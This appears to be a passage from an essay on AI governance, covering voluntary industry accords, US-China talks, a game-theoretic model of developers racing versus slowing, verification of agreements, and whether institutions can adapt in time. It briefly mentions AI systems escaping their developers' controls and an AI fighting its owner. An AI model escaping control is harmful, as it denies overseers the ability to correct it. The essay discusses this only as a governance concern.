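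Governments have so far relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Auditors could still matter, because an agreement to slow down would need people who can inspect what the companies are doing.

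The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation, but neither country has agreed to limit what its developers build.

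### Why developers race, and what verification changes

Two developers may race even if both prefer a slower pace. In the table, each can slow down or race, and the numbers are made-up payoffs to the developer making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between people and an AI system that might fight its owner. Each side does better by 1 if it races, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if neither raced.

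Verification alone does not help here. Even if an inspector proved that the rival had slowed, the developer would still gain 1 by racing. The inspector's findings have to lead to a penalty. If inspectors catch a lone racer half the time, a penalty above 2 brings the average payoff from racing below the 3 it would get from slowing.

If a penalty or some other loss cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, a developer whose rival slows does better by slowing too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the result depends on whether each developer trusts the other to slow. A developer that thinks its rival will slow with probability p expects 3p from slowing and 1 + p from racing, so it slows only if p is above one half. Verification can be enough here, because each developer only needs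 assurance that the other has slowed.

Racing can also become less attractive without a government penalty, because a developer whose AI system escapes its controls can lose customers and weeks of work and face lawsuits. The pauses of 2026 fit this explanation. But this incentive for restraint weakens once a company believes it has fixed the fault.

Repeated dealings can also make restraint worthwhile, even with the original payoffs. Suppose each developer slows as long as the other does, and races from then on if it catches the other racing. A developer that races secretly for three rounds gets 12, compared with 9 for staying slow. After its rival finds out, both race and get 1 a round. By the end of the fifth round the cheater has 14, but it would have had 15 if both had stayed slow. Faster detection reduces the gain from cheating. But if three rounds of secret progress gave the cheater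 a permanent lead, the threat of its rival racing later would not deter it.

If one company racing ahead is enough to spoil an agreement to slow down, each additional developer makes it harder for the others to trust that the agreement will hold. When a company thinks each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is about 59%. With ten rivals, it is about 35%. This is a reason to start with the few companies that can train the most capable models, and to include Chinese developers before the group becomes much larger.

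An agreement to slow AI development also depends on what inspectors can detect. A large data centre is hard to hide because it draws as much electricity as a city, but from outside, a forbidden training run looks much like ordinary work for customers. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference. They would be less able to notice a better training method that needs no extra computing, so an agreement that limits only the size of training runs would probably slow progress less than intended.

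### Can anyone design the institutions in time?

More time helps only if people can use it well. The critic of contractualist alignment who cited China's failure to meet the challenge of industrial Europe doubts that they can, because the social sciences are too weak. Social science has improved since China faced that challenge, but the critic argues that the problem has also become harder, because AI changes faster than steam power did and may have abilities unlike any that people have dealt with before.

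The dates support the complaint that institutions adapt slowly. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842, and the imperial court kept selecting officials by examinations on classical texts until 1905. That 63-year delay is close to the upper end of the lag Ogburn found for accident compensation in the United States.

Japan faced much the same threat and did far better. A new government took power in 1868, adopted a constitution in 1889 and defeated China in a war in 1895. So some societies can redesign themselves in a generation, even though China did not. But Japan could borrow from institutions that already worked, including the Prussian constitution and the British navy. No country has tested institutions for advanced AI that others could adopt. Japan's reforms also led to an aggressive empire, so adapting quickly does not guarantee a good result.

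Research on American government also supports the critic, because political scientists still disagree about whose opinion policy follows. If they cannot say which reforms would help a familiar kind of government follow its voters, it is hard to be confident in detailed plans for a society full of AI agents.

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper expects a long series of difficulties that people will have to keep studying and correcting, rather than one critical moment at which humanity succeeds or fails. His main comparison is with nuclear weapons. They reliably work as their users intend, so the technical problem is almost solved, and the remaining danger is institutional. He would give priority to building up governments' expertise, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters, none of which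 requires anyone to know the right final set of rules.

Casper's critics make two serious objections. One is that institutions cannot replace technical work. A government may enforce safety procedures very well, but somebody must first invent procedures that are safe, as engineers did for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Casper agrees that technical solutions are useful, but thinks companies give them too much attention.

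The other objection is that the task will last a few decades at most, because AI systems much more capable than people will solve the coordination problems that defeat institutions today. This seems too optimistic. Such systems can find a bargain that leaves everyone better off, but finding it does not make a developer give up an advantage it would rather keep. People would also need working institutions to establish that the systems were trustworthy before relying on their advice.

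Casper's approach could still take too long. One critic guesses that large institutions need at least three years to change substantially, even with AI's help. If so, and AI becomes dangerous less than three years after it becomes good enough to improve institutions, the improvement would come too late. Nobody knows how long that interval will be, so there is reason to start with measures that don't need AI, such as hiring technical staff and requiring companies to report incidents.

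In 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to design a system of fixed exchange rates and the bodies to run it, including the International Monetary Fund. The fixed rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but the Fund survived and took on other work. Its founders did not need to foresee the next 30 years, because governments could abandon the fixed rates when they stopped working. Institutions for AI would also need the freedom to change their rules, and they could lose it if they gave AI systems powers that people could no longer take back, such as control of an army or a tax system.
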